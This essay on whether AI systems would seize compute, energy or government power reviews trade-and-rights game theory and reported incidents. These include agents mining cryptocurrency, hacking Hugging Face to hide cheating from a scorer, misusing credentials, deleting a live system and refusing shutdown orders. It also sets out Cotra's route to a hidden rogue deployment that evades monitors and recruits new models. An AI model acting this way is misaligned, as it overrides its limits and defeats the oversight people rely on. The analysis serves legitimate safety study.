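Matthew Barnett, a researcher who is less worried about takeover, replied to Carlsmith that lawful ways of gaining power deserve more weight. An AI could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy "a gargantuan number of paperclips". Going to war would waste resources, and the AI might lose. Other AIs would also resist if a conquest threatened their own aims, so a future war might set one alliance of people and AIs against another. Barnett adds that if conflicting values were enough to cause a violent takeover, the rest of the world would already have disempowered Barnett, whose values almost nobody on Earth fully shares.

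Those lawful options mostly don't exist yet, since an AI can't own property or enforce a contract. Salib and Goldstein model the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If people and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 points instead of 3,000.

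Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. A court could then enforce small bargains, such as some compute in exchange for a vaccine design. It could not enforce a general peace treaty, because a serious breach might leave no court to hear the case. If every small bargain is worth 3 points to each side, 1,667 of them are worth 5,001 to each, which is more than either side could win by attacking.

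That total leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just increase the number of bargains needed for cooperation to win. But in their model, discounting can make attack the better choice however many bargains follow. If each bargain counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3,000 points, and attack still wins. Cooperation wins only if the loss is below 0.06 per cent per bargain. A small chance, each time, that people will cancel the arrangement has the same effect. The case for trade is therefore strongest for an AI that expects people to keep dealing with it for a long time, and the possibility of shutdown and the presence of rivals undermine that expectation.

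Trust matters even when trade is worth more than 5,000 points. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 points instead of none. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting AIs rights early, while they are too weak to be dangerous, as a costly signal that people intend to cooperate.

### Would people have anything to sell?

Trade can last only if people have something to offer, and Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to explain what that might be. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour but charge only $300. The lawyer should hire the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in legal fees she could have earned. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at every job might still pay them to maintain its servers if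 it could use its computing time for more valuable work. This doesn't guarantee good wages. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* points out that the theory shows that both parties gain from trade, but not how they divide the gains.

A more serious objection is that the theory compares trading only with leaving each other alone. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* notes that it doesn't rule out one side doing even better by killing the other and taking its property. Europeans, for example, traded with Native Americans and also took their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's point that the theory never guaranteed that owners would keep their horses once they had cars. The essay adds that nobody needs to pay people they can force to work.

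Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the differences in power between human groups are far smaller than the difference between people and a superintelligence would be. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not restrain an AI that could win a war with almost no losses. They intend it for systems of roughly human ability, for which a war would bring heavy losses and an uncertain outcome.

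Because war is destructive, a deal could leave both those systems and people better off than fighting. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 per cent. If the AI instead had a nine in ten chance of winning, it could expect 72 per cent from war and people could expect 8. A peaceful deal would still be possible, but people would get only between 8 and 28 per cent.

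A deal can fail when one side is expected to grow much stronger. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and an AI would have a 20 per cent chance of winning it today but a 90 per cent chance in five years. People can expect 64 per cent of resources if they fight now and at most 28 per cent from a bargain later. Unless the AI can commit itself not to use its future strength, people have a reason to strike first, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to hide its progress. Political scientists call this a Thucydides trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, but they concede that giving AIs rights might in some cases only postpone a conflict until the AI was stronger. Such rights are therefore a poor substitute for alignment, though they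 might reduce the danger from an AI whose alignment had partly failed.

### When would energy become the thing they fought over?

It is not worth fighting a war over energy while more power stations are cheap to build. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI's incentive to trade with people depends on which resource limits it most. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI that was short of chips could save chips by hiring people and paying them in energy. But people do need energy, so an AI that was short of energy and could do the work more efficiently than people would gain nothing by hiring them. Its incentive would be to seize the world's power production and let people "starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might escape this shortage by helping to build fusion reactors.

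Heat would limit computing on Earth even with fusion power. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the Earth loses heat almost entirely by radiating it into space. The planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates about as much. If fusion, fission or fossil fuels added 1 per cent to that, or 1,200 terawatts, the Earth would warm until it radiated 1 per cent more. Radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the temperature would have to rise by about a quarter of 1 per cent, which is 0.7°C at the surface. Feedbacks would add to this, mainly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. If the climate responds as strongly to this heat as it does to carbon dioxide, the total would be nearly 2°C, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases.

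Data centres are a long way from that. They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 0.055 terawatts. To reach 1,200 terawatts, their use would have to grow about 22,000-fold, or double 14.4 times. The first six doublings would take them past the world's present electricity use. At the pace the IEA expects up to 2030, one doubling takes about five years, and all 14.4 would take about 74. If AI-run industry doubled its energy use every year, it would reach 1,200 terawatts in just over 14 years.

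The end would come quickly, because each doubling adds more heat than all the earlier ones together. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against Barnett with an extreme case in which AIs bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution, then spread fusion-powered factories across the ocean floor until the oceans boil. Barnett answered that this would be violent and unlawful. Kokotajlo replied that legal lobbying could replace the bribes, and that people don't usually call pollution violence. By the simple radiation rule, boiling the oceans would take seven or eight doublings beyond the 1 per cent mark, though feedbacks would reduce that number, and crops and cities would be in trouble long before then.

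People and an AI would come into conflict over energy on Earth once people set a limit on the warming they would accept from energy use. Until then, the AI could pay for more power stations and leave everyone else's supply alone. At the limit, each extra terawatt for the AI would have to come from someone else's share. People might refuse to sell at any price, and an AI whose machines could tolerate higher temperatures than wheat can would have a reason to want a higher limit.

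Solar panels would ease the heat problem, because they mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but they need space. At an average of 40 watts per square metre, 1,200 terawatts would require about 30 million square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Africa, so the AI would compete with people for land.

Computers in space could avoid both limits. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that built on a large scale around the Sun could use nearly all of that energy without taking any of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky compares the Earth's share to $77 out of a billionaire's fortune, and argues that a superintelligence would still take it if it could make more from that sunlight than people could offer in return. An AI that cared even slightly about people could leave them their sunlight and give up almost none of the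 energy available to it.

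## What have AI systems done so far with resources that were not theirs?

No AI system has come close to controlling an energy supply, but several have used chips, servers or money without permission. In most known cases, agents did this to finish a task or to cheat on a test. It is harder to explain why one agent used its developers' chips to mine cryptocurrency. Researchers who have tested models for power-seeking have found little of it, though their experiments were short and often artificial.

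### Chips diverted to cryptocurrency mining

The mining agent was ROME, which a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba describes in *Let It Flow* (2025). The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of the tasks involved repairing or testing software. The agent worked in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to keep it from affecting other machines.

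Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers being used to train an AI agent. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records, it found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The team also found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

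The agent had diverted GPUs from its training to mine cryptocurrency, which raised the cost of the training. It had also opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside computer. Neither action was requested in a prompt or needed to complete the agent's tasks. The connection could have been a step towards something larger, but the team doesn't report what the agent did with it.

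The team calls these events "instrumental side effects" of training an agent that can use tools. Mining fits the theory of instrumental convergence unusually well, since money can buy more compute. But the team observed only the agent's actions. It doesn't report how many chips, how much time or how much money was involved, and it quotes none of the agent's reasoning. An agent raising money for a purpose would also need an account it could later spend from, and the team doesn't report that ROME had one.

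There are less dramatic explanations. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, ROME made no conscious decision to go rogue, and its training data may have included examples of automated mining. The article also presents the mining as a way to get a high score, a claim the team doesn't make. It is hard to see how mining would help an agent pass a test of software repair. Alternatively, the agent may have run somebody else's program without knowing that it contained mining software. Criminals sometimes hide such software in free code, and the team drew training tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. The logs could look much the same in that case, but the agent would have been careless rather than trying to acquire resources.

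The team responded by writing training examples in which an agent avoids a hidden security trap. It also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' request for comment, so the evidence about ROME's motive is still the team's short summary of its own logs.

### Resources taken to pass a test

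The largest known incident took place in July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test began to cooperate without permission, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took full control of one, looking for information that would help them hide their cheating from the test's scorer. These figures come from *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that considers losing control of AI the world's most pressing problem. Agents in a separate test later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. OpenAI noticed that something was wrong only after that, on 19 July.

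The evidence about motive is much better here than for ROME, because the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About a third of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying. Some agents wrote that attacking a real company fell outside their assignment. One carried on, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. The agents targeted the servers for the data they expected to find there. Neither Axios nor 80,000 Hours reports that they used the servers' computing power to run copies of themselves.

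The agents also did less to preserve themselves than a simple reading of Bostrom's list would suggest. Some gave up their own chance of success so that the group could try risky experiments. One reasoned that its own utility might already be near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another, running out of its computing allowance, passed its work to a successor that had more left. This still fits the theory, because an agent whose only goal is to get the work done loses little by stopping if another agent can finish it.

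Messages are imperfect evidence, because a model's written reasons may not be what caused its behaviour. The outside investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, also had only six days and examined a small part of the episode. They relied heavily on AI tools that sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes. Their investigation did not cover the break-in at OpenAI's own cluster, so there is the least independent evidence about the one event in which agents gained control of a large amount of compute.

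A much smaller case shows how an agent can exceed its budget without attacking anyone. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents $500 per run to improve a smaller model by training it and rewriting the software around it. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found login details that were meant only for running Opus 5 itself. It used them to send requests to about 14 models, and 15 of the requests succeeded, at a cost of about $0.06. A second AI agent, which the researchers had assigned to watch the experiments, reported this, and the researchers stopped the run and excluded it from their results.

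Opus 5 had checked its balance before and after each request, so it was evidently testing whether the requests would count against its budget. Why it wanted them is less clear, because the run ended before it could use them. It probably wasn't short of money, since it spent $1,910 of the $2,500 available in its five completed runs under the same conditions. The rules also allowed it to learn from only one advanced model, Opus 5 itself, so it may have wanted access to other models. Either way, the simplest explanation is that it was looking for an easier way to do its assigned job.

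Other developers searched their records after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies, or about one run in 47,000. It blamed an outside evaluator's faulty set-up. The UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, or about one run in 12. The rates differ too much for both to measure a general tendency of AI systems, and the choice of task and the quality of the sandbox probably explain much of the gap. Breaking into a real computer by mistake, when the task was to break into a practice one, is also different from taking a server in order to keep it.

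### How often do models take more than a task needs?

Incidents become public because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how common this behaviour is. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tried to measure it directly by putting seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in charge of a simulated computer and giving them ordinary maintenance jobs. The models could do every job without seeking extra power, but extra power offered some advantage. For example, a model that had to create a read-only account for an auditor might also give itself unrestricted access.

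Each model worked through the same ten jobs in a row, with up to 25 steps per job, and repeated the series ten times under each of four conditions. In two conditions, the instructions threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests. In two, they warned that people would check for shortcuts. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the records for self-preservation, unnecessary privileges, resource acquisition, unauthorised changes to the system and concealment.

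| Condition | Jobs | Flagged as power-seeking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat or warning | 700 | 14 | 2.00% |
| Threat of termination | 700 | 7 | 1.00% |
| Warning about shortcuts | 700 | 15 | 2.14% |
| Both | 700 | 15 | 2.14% |

The judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 jobs, or 1.82 per cent. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these flags and found the other 11 jobs harmless. After this correction, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The threat of termination did not make power-seeking more common. The judge flagged 22 of the 1,400 jobs with the threat and 29 of the 1,400 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

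Resource acquisition, the category closest to seizing compute, averaged only 0.87 per cent. The category also covers unnecessary data collection and network scanning, so the score does not measure the seizure of compute alone. The category scores are also rough. GPT-5 mini scored 3.7 per cent for resource acquisition but only 0.8 per cent for power-seeking overall, even though power-seeking is supposed to include resource acquisition.

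Azarm and colleagues recorded each model's stated reasoning alongside its commands, and the reasoning often made a suspicious action look less like a grab for power. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate largely because it kept starting the next job on the list before anyone had assigned it. The researchers attributed much of this to hallucination, in which a model treats its own guesses as facts. When threatened with termination, Claude Opus 4.6 went back to jobs it had failed. It wrote, "I'm at 69%," and tried to raise its score above 70. This was a kind of self-preservation, but the model acted openly and did more of its assigned work.

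Some models also refused to stop. When Azarm and colleagues sent a security alert telling the model to abandon its job, Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent. The researchers counted these refusals separately from power-seeking. The alert contained the right code, but both models questioned whether it was genuine, and Opus 4.6 suspected that an impostor had copied the code. A model that ignores a real order because it treats the order as fake is a serious problem for the people in charge, whether or not it is trying to keep itself running.

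Models misbehaved more when they were struggling. The judge flagged 8.7 per cent of jobs that took 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0 per cent of those with five or fewer. Hallucination may explain part of this, since a longer job gives a model more chances to lose track. But the pattern resembles what happened at Hugging Face, where agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to succeed.

The experiment would probably have caught blatant power-seeking. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and resist termination, the judge flagged all 40 runs. The experiment could have missed subtler cases, because people checked only a sample of the 2,749 jobs that the judge had marked harmless. The researchers had also adjusted the judge to ignore some unneeded uses of administrator powers, and the judge was one of the seven models under test. If the confirmed rate of one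 job in 70 held in ordinary use, a company whose agents did a million such jobs would see about 14,000 cases.

### Do models prefer that AI systems have more chips?

Another way to study motive is to ask models to choose between outcomes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, wrote 50 outcomes and had five models choose between every pair. In one outcome an AI system gains control over 100 high-end GPUs, and in another it gains control over 100,000. Others include receiving a million dollars, preventing a death, saving 100 cats, a nuclear war, and the model stopping an attempt to shut it down.

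Fifty outcomes make 1,225 pairs. Each model judged every pair 20 times in each of five settings, for a total of 122,500 choices per model. In the neutral setting, the model only compared the two outcomes. In the others, it chose between them while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The researchers then gave each outcome a score. A wider gap between two outcomes' scores meant that the model chose the higher-scoring one more consistently.

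The broad order of these preferences stayed the same when the setting changed. The models' full rankings in different settings had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. The average was also 0.96 among the six outcomes about AI power, including the two about chips. But from one setting to another, those six outcomes moved by an average of 2.7 places in the full list of 50, and their value relative to a million dollars typically changed by a factor of 2.3.

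In their written findings, Trhlik and colleagues discuss how steady the preferences are, but not whether the models favour AI systems gaining chips. In one result that points the other way, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, and for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

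Even a strong preference for the chip outcomes would be weak evidence that a model would take chips. The outcomes refer to "an AI system", not to the model that is answering, and its choice on a questionnaire has no consequences for it. The shifting values also fit poorly with the single fixed goal assumed in many of the theoretical arguments. But a model could still pursue a goal strongly within one task, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did for days.

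### How good is the experimental evidence?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of earlier systems. It used theoretical accounts of how people might lose control to a power-seeking AI to identify eight properties that such an AI would need. Some studies covered more than one property, so the review contains 25 assessments.

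| Property | Meaning | Assessments for and against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Making and carrying out plans independently | 3 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Creating and maintaining copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that worked in training | 1 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
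| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the scoring of a task | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to reach a goal | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

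Three of the researchers independently rated each assessment on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure, content validity is whether it covers the whole of that property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. The raters could choose "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided.

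The researchers called an assessment speculative if it had even one mark of "insufficient". If it had none, and at least two marks of "reasonable", they judged the property highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on the result. They counted anything in between as weak evidence. They then combined the assessments of each property, and called the property speculative if the evidence for and against it was about equal.

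The overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than how likely the event is. No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity. Only one assessment received the top grade, and it was evidence against situational awareness.

Autonomous replication is the property that matters most for covertly acquiring compute. It was rated "speculative" because two studies disagree. Pan and colleagues reported that AI systems could copy themselves without human help. Black and colleagues tested models on the separate skills that replication requires and found that they fell short. The two studies received the same marks for validity, so under the rules they cancelled out. Neither showed a model keeping copies running despite realistic obstacles, such as having to find more compute and avoid detection.

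The evidence on self-preservation is also less relevant to seizing compute than it sounds. Uuk and colleagues point out that neither of the two studies tested whether models would acquire resources to protect themselves. One study put 16 models in staged crises where only a harmful act would protect their goal, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given. In the other, a model behaved differently when it believed that training would change its values, but much less so when the researchers removed explicit information about that threat.

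The researchers' verdicts depend on how strict the marking is. The three raters gave identical marks on 60 per cent of the 75 scores, and two of them agreed on nearly all the rest. With stricter marking, only strategic deception would remain weakly plausible, and five of the other properties would fall to speculative. With more generous marking, agency and strategic deception would become highly plausible. The researchers also chose influential studies, and striking results attract more attention than null results. That bias should have made the evidence for danger look stronger, but the raters still found it weak.

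The review appeared in October 2026 but covers only systems available up to the middle of 2025, so it leaves out ROME, SysAdmin and the attack on Hugging Face. Its main criticism of the experiments is that their results may not carry over to the real world. The attack partly answers this criticism, because the agents took over real servers whose owner had not agreed to a test. It is most relevant to reward hacking and deception, because the agents were cheating and tried to hide it, and it is much weaker evidence about replication.

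Better experiments may not close that gap. Uuk and colleagues note that the most dangerous properties may be impossible to test both realistically and responsibly. A fully realistic test of replication, for instance, would let a model try to copy itself onto machines without their owners' consent.

### Has any system gathered resources for a lasting aim?

None of these cases shows an AI system gathering resources for an aim that outlasted its task. Such a system would probably keep chips or money after the task ended, or use them for the same purpose in unrelated tasks. It might also hide them even when doing so didn't improve its score. The agents that attacked Hugging Face hid their actions, but they did so to fool the scorer. Opus 5 got around its budget while working on its assigned task.

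ROME is the best candidate because its mining had no obvious connection with its tasks and happened in several training runs. But repetition alone doesn't imply a lasting purpose. Reinforcement learning can turn an accidental action into a habit if it happens to occur in attempts that score well, and a mining program hidden in one of the tasks would start again whenever the agent returned to that task. Evidence that the agent had kept the proceeds or tried to spend them would be much stronger.

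The experiments gave models little chance to show a long-term aim. A SysAdmin run covered only ten jobs, and an agent with long-term plans would gain little from extra access to a simulated computer that the researchers were about to delete. Carlsmith's account of the incentives also allows that a capable system might be waiting until it is more likely to succeed.

Good behaviour can't rule out that a system is waiting to act on a larger plan, because it would look much like a system with no such plan. But today's agents are not very secretive. Agents at OpenAI discussed their cheating in thousands of messages, and Opus 4.6 explained exactly why it was going back to its failed jobs. If such systems often had larger plans, some trace of them would probably have turned up by now. The evidence is incomplete, however, because the OpenAI agents found a way to disguise their commands that altered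 parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined.

Most of the known cases fit a more modest motive: an agent takes a resource within reach because it is stuck, or because the resource makes success easier. That motive normally disappears when the task ends, which limits what the agent has reason to take. But an agent with a year-long assignment could have reason to keep a stolen server for a year.

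## How might an AI get from a few servers to power over governments?

Published warnings describe three ways AI systems could go from a small amount of compute to power over governments. The systems could spread inside the company that develops them, they could take over machines across the internet, or people could willingly hand them the work and the decisions. The early steps are easier to believe than the final step of gaining power over governments, because armed forces keep most of their weapons offline and need people to operate them.

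### Through the company that built it

The most detailed account of how this could happen comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR and one of the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, she starts with the fact that, as far as the investigators could tell, the agents in that attack had no way to start more agents. OpenAI had given each of them a task and a fixed computing allowance. Cotra thinks they probably would have started more if one of them had found an easy way to do it. Agents with an employee's permissions could start new ones with the monitoring switched off and tell them to work on better ways of cheating.

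One route could start with a rogue deployment inside an AI company. Cotra imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents using a small part of the company's compute that staff might overlook. New models appear every few weeks, and the rogue agents could send each one instructions for joining them. With deeper access to the company's systems, they could alter a new model's training data to make it loyal to the group. Each stronger recruit would make the group better at hiding. The company would keep buying chips and paying for electricity, so the group could grow without seizing either.

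The later steps depend on how much work people delegate to AI. In Cotra's account, quoted in Steckler's *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), the swarm could come to control the company and the development of its future models. By then, governments and militaries might depend fully on those systems, "making it possible to seize hard power", meaning the ability to use force.

Before the attack, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) described parts of this story, with agents that sabotage safety work, set up an unauthorised deployment and spread malware across a developer's own servers.

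Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the first step, setting up a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. She said that if agents can't already do this, they quite likely will be able to within six months "unless there's a dramatic improvement in the security posture". She was speaking after the investigators published their report in late August 2026, so the period runs to roughly March 2027. She did not predict that agents would set up such a deployment in that time, or that a takeover would follow. She added that she lacked the expertise and inside knowledge to say how hard the deployment would be at a particular company.

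To hide for long, agents would have to be much better at avoiding people's attention than the ones at OpenAI were. When some of those agents gained administrator access to a company cluster, their activity was so conspicuous that security staff quickly noticed and shut them down. The agents had read that an AI would check their transcripts, so they worked on fooling the AI. Cotra suspects this is why they were so clumsy at hiding from people. If they had read that people would check, she thinks they would probably have put the same effort into fooling people, for instance by reading staff messages to see whether anyone had noticed them. This is plausible, but OpenAI has withdrawn the main model involved, so nobody outside the company can rerun the test with different instructions.

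The motive is harder to explain. The agents in the known incidents were mostly trying to finish a task, and a takeover would have to continue long after any one task ended. Cotra answers that the helpers' job could continue after the first agents' test ends. If many such groups arose, those that happened to keep themselves running and recruit new models would outlast the others. A lasting aim could then emerge even though no agent began with one. Nobody has seen this happen, and it would require a group to survive repeated replacements of the company's models.

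The sequence also requires the company's staff to miss the extra agents, and other AI systems not to report them. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for a single test, so a few hundred more might be hard to spot. In the records Cotra studied, agents seldom considered telling a person about the cheating, and each time they decided against it. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, points out that copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so they don't check each other as a group of different people would. But when Claude Opus 5 went around its budget in the RSIGym experiments, the agent assigned to watch the experiments reported it. Agents assigned to watch others may be more willing to report them than agents working on the same task.

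### How many agents could a few thousand chips run?

The Chinese model Kimi K3 gives an idea of the hardware that Cotra's foothold would need. Each copy runs on 8 to 32 chips and can serve many agents at once because the chips process requests in batches. AMD's settings allowed 64 requests at a time, so one copy could serve 64 agents if each always had one request in progress.

| Agents | Copies of the model | Chips, at 8 per copy | Chips, at 32 per copy |
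|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 128 | 512 |
| 10,000 | 157 | 1,256 | 5,024 |
| 200,000 | 3,125 | 25,000 | 100,000 |

These figures are rough. A copy could serve more than 64 agents, because agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish. But long tasks take up more memory, which reduces the number, and 64 agents sharing 8 chips might work slowly.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had the equivalent of about 3.1 to 4.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, an average of 1 to 1.6 million each. If each of the 5,024 chips that the table gives for ten thousand agents is worth three H100s, those agents would use 1 to 1.5 per cent of an average company's compute. While chips are scarce, somebody would probably notice that many missing. A hundred agents would need less than one 72-chip rack, and their activity could be mistaken for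 an experiment that someone forgot to switch off. Cotra's lower figures are therefore more convincing for a group trying to stay hidden.

Control of a company would matter so much because an AI could use the company's chips without buying or building anything. With 100,000 of them, it could run 200,000 agents at the less favourable rate or 800,000 at the better one (bottom row).

### Across the internet

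Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries about a swarm that spreads outside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes slowing AI development, Amodei (2026) writes that a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that in 6 to 12 months from the time of writing, or between March and September 2027, such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. A botnet is a network of infected computers that someone controls remotely without the owners' permission.

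The warning assumes that capabilities improve quickly and alignment does not. It describes what a swarm could do, without predicting that one will do it. The agents would need little motive, because they could take over machines for the same reason as in July, to get past an obstacle in a task. The scenario also relies on ordinary inattention, since owners often leave known security flaws unrepaired for months.

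Removing such a swarm could be difficult. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel cites Hugging Face's finding that the agents had programs on 11 of its machines that kept restarting themselves, so the company had to wipe and rebuild a core cluster. He doubts that every other computer in the world is better protected than Hugging Face's were.

Most of the computers in a botnet would be no use for running a leading model. The largest gaming graphics cards have 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 49 of them to hold the 1,560 gigabytes of Kimi K3. For each fragment of a word the model produces, the machines would have to work in sequence, passing results from one to the next. If every transfer over the internet took 0.03 seconds, a single fragment would take about a second and a half, and a task of 10,000 fragments would take about four hours. The network could handle many tasks at once, but each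 agent would be very slow. It would also be fragile, because if each machine had a 1 per cent chance of going offline in any given hour, there would be a 39 per cent chance of losing at least one of the 49 in that hour. Data centres avoid both problems with fast cables and on-site technicians.

A swarm could still use home computers for simpler jobs, such as storing spare copies of its weights or overloading websites, while it did its thinking on a few stolen servers. Defenders would then mainly need to find those servers. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI about how to detect systems outside human control. It concludes that the most reliable place to look is the traffic to the few cloud providers that run the leading models, because a capable agent has to send a request there for every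 step of its reasoning.

That method works less well for models whose weights anyone can download. Cotra suggests that rogue agents unable to copy their own weights might set up an open model elsewhere and tell it to help them. If the open model ran on a stolen server, its requests would never reach the big providers. Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders can see less as agents move onto local machines.

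Even if Amodei is right about the botnet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would not give an AI power over governments. A swarm could threaten to disrupt banks and hospitals, but a government might respond by disconnecting networks and rebuilding them. The swarm could make the government obey only if the government could not wait out the threat or could no longer function without the swarm's help.

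### Without any seizure

People might create that dependence themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers. If AI systems do all these jobs more cheaply, states and companies have less reason to look after the people they used to rely on. This could happen without any AI planning a takeover, even if each one does exactly what its owner asks.

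An electricity company, for example, might let an AI system run its grid and use the savings to cut its prices. Its competitors would have to do the same or lose customers. After ten years, few engineers would know how to run a grid by hand. A government that then wanted to limit the electricity going to data centres would depend on AI systems for advice about the consequences, and on the companies that own those systems for much of its tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect such changes to reinforce each other, because wealth buys influence over politics and culture, and politics and culture shape the rules of the economy.

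This path requires AI systems that are good and cheap enough to replace most workers, including officials and soldiers. They would have to be much more capable than an AI needs to be to gain a hidden foothold. The path requires no hostile motive, and people might see clearly what was happening but be unable to stop without losing out to competitors who carried on.

Inattention can speed the process up, though. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, the people in charge review their work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually give them authority that nobody meant to hand over. They also describe a case from December 2025, in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was supposed to fix a routine bug. It chose to delete and rebuild a live system as the most efficient solution, using access the company had given it, and caused a 13-hour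 outage.

The outage ended after 13 hours, which also shows that what people delegate to AI today is far from enough to disempower them. A slow process leaves time for elections, regulation and court cases. The owners of the AI systems might also keep control of them after everyone else had lost influence, which would concentrate power in the owners' hands. AI would gain control only if the owners also became unable to take back the decisions they had delegated.

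### Could an AI defeat an army?

An AI that had taken over a company or a large part of the internet would still face governments with armies. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who now studies AI governance, doubts that it could overcome them. He writes that the AI would have to take control of existing weapons, build its own or convince militaries not to fight.

Taking control of existing weapons would be difficult because most of them are not connected to anything an AI could reach. The United States has more than 2 million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, and hundreds of warships. People operate and guard these weapons and generally keep them off the internet. Steckler, one of hundreds of company commanders, was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could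 have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most military drones today have human pilots, and someone has to switch the drones on or load them onto a catapult.

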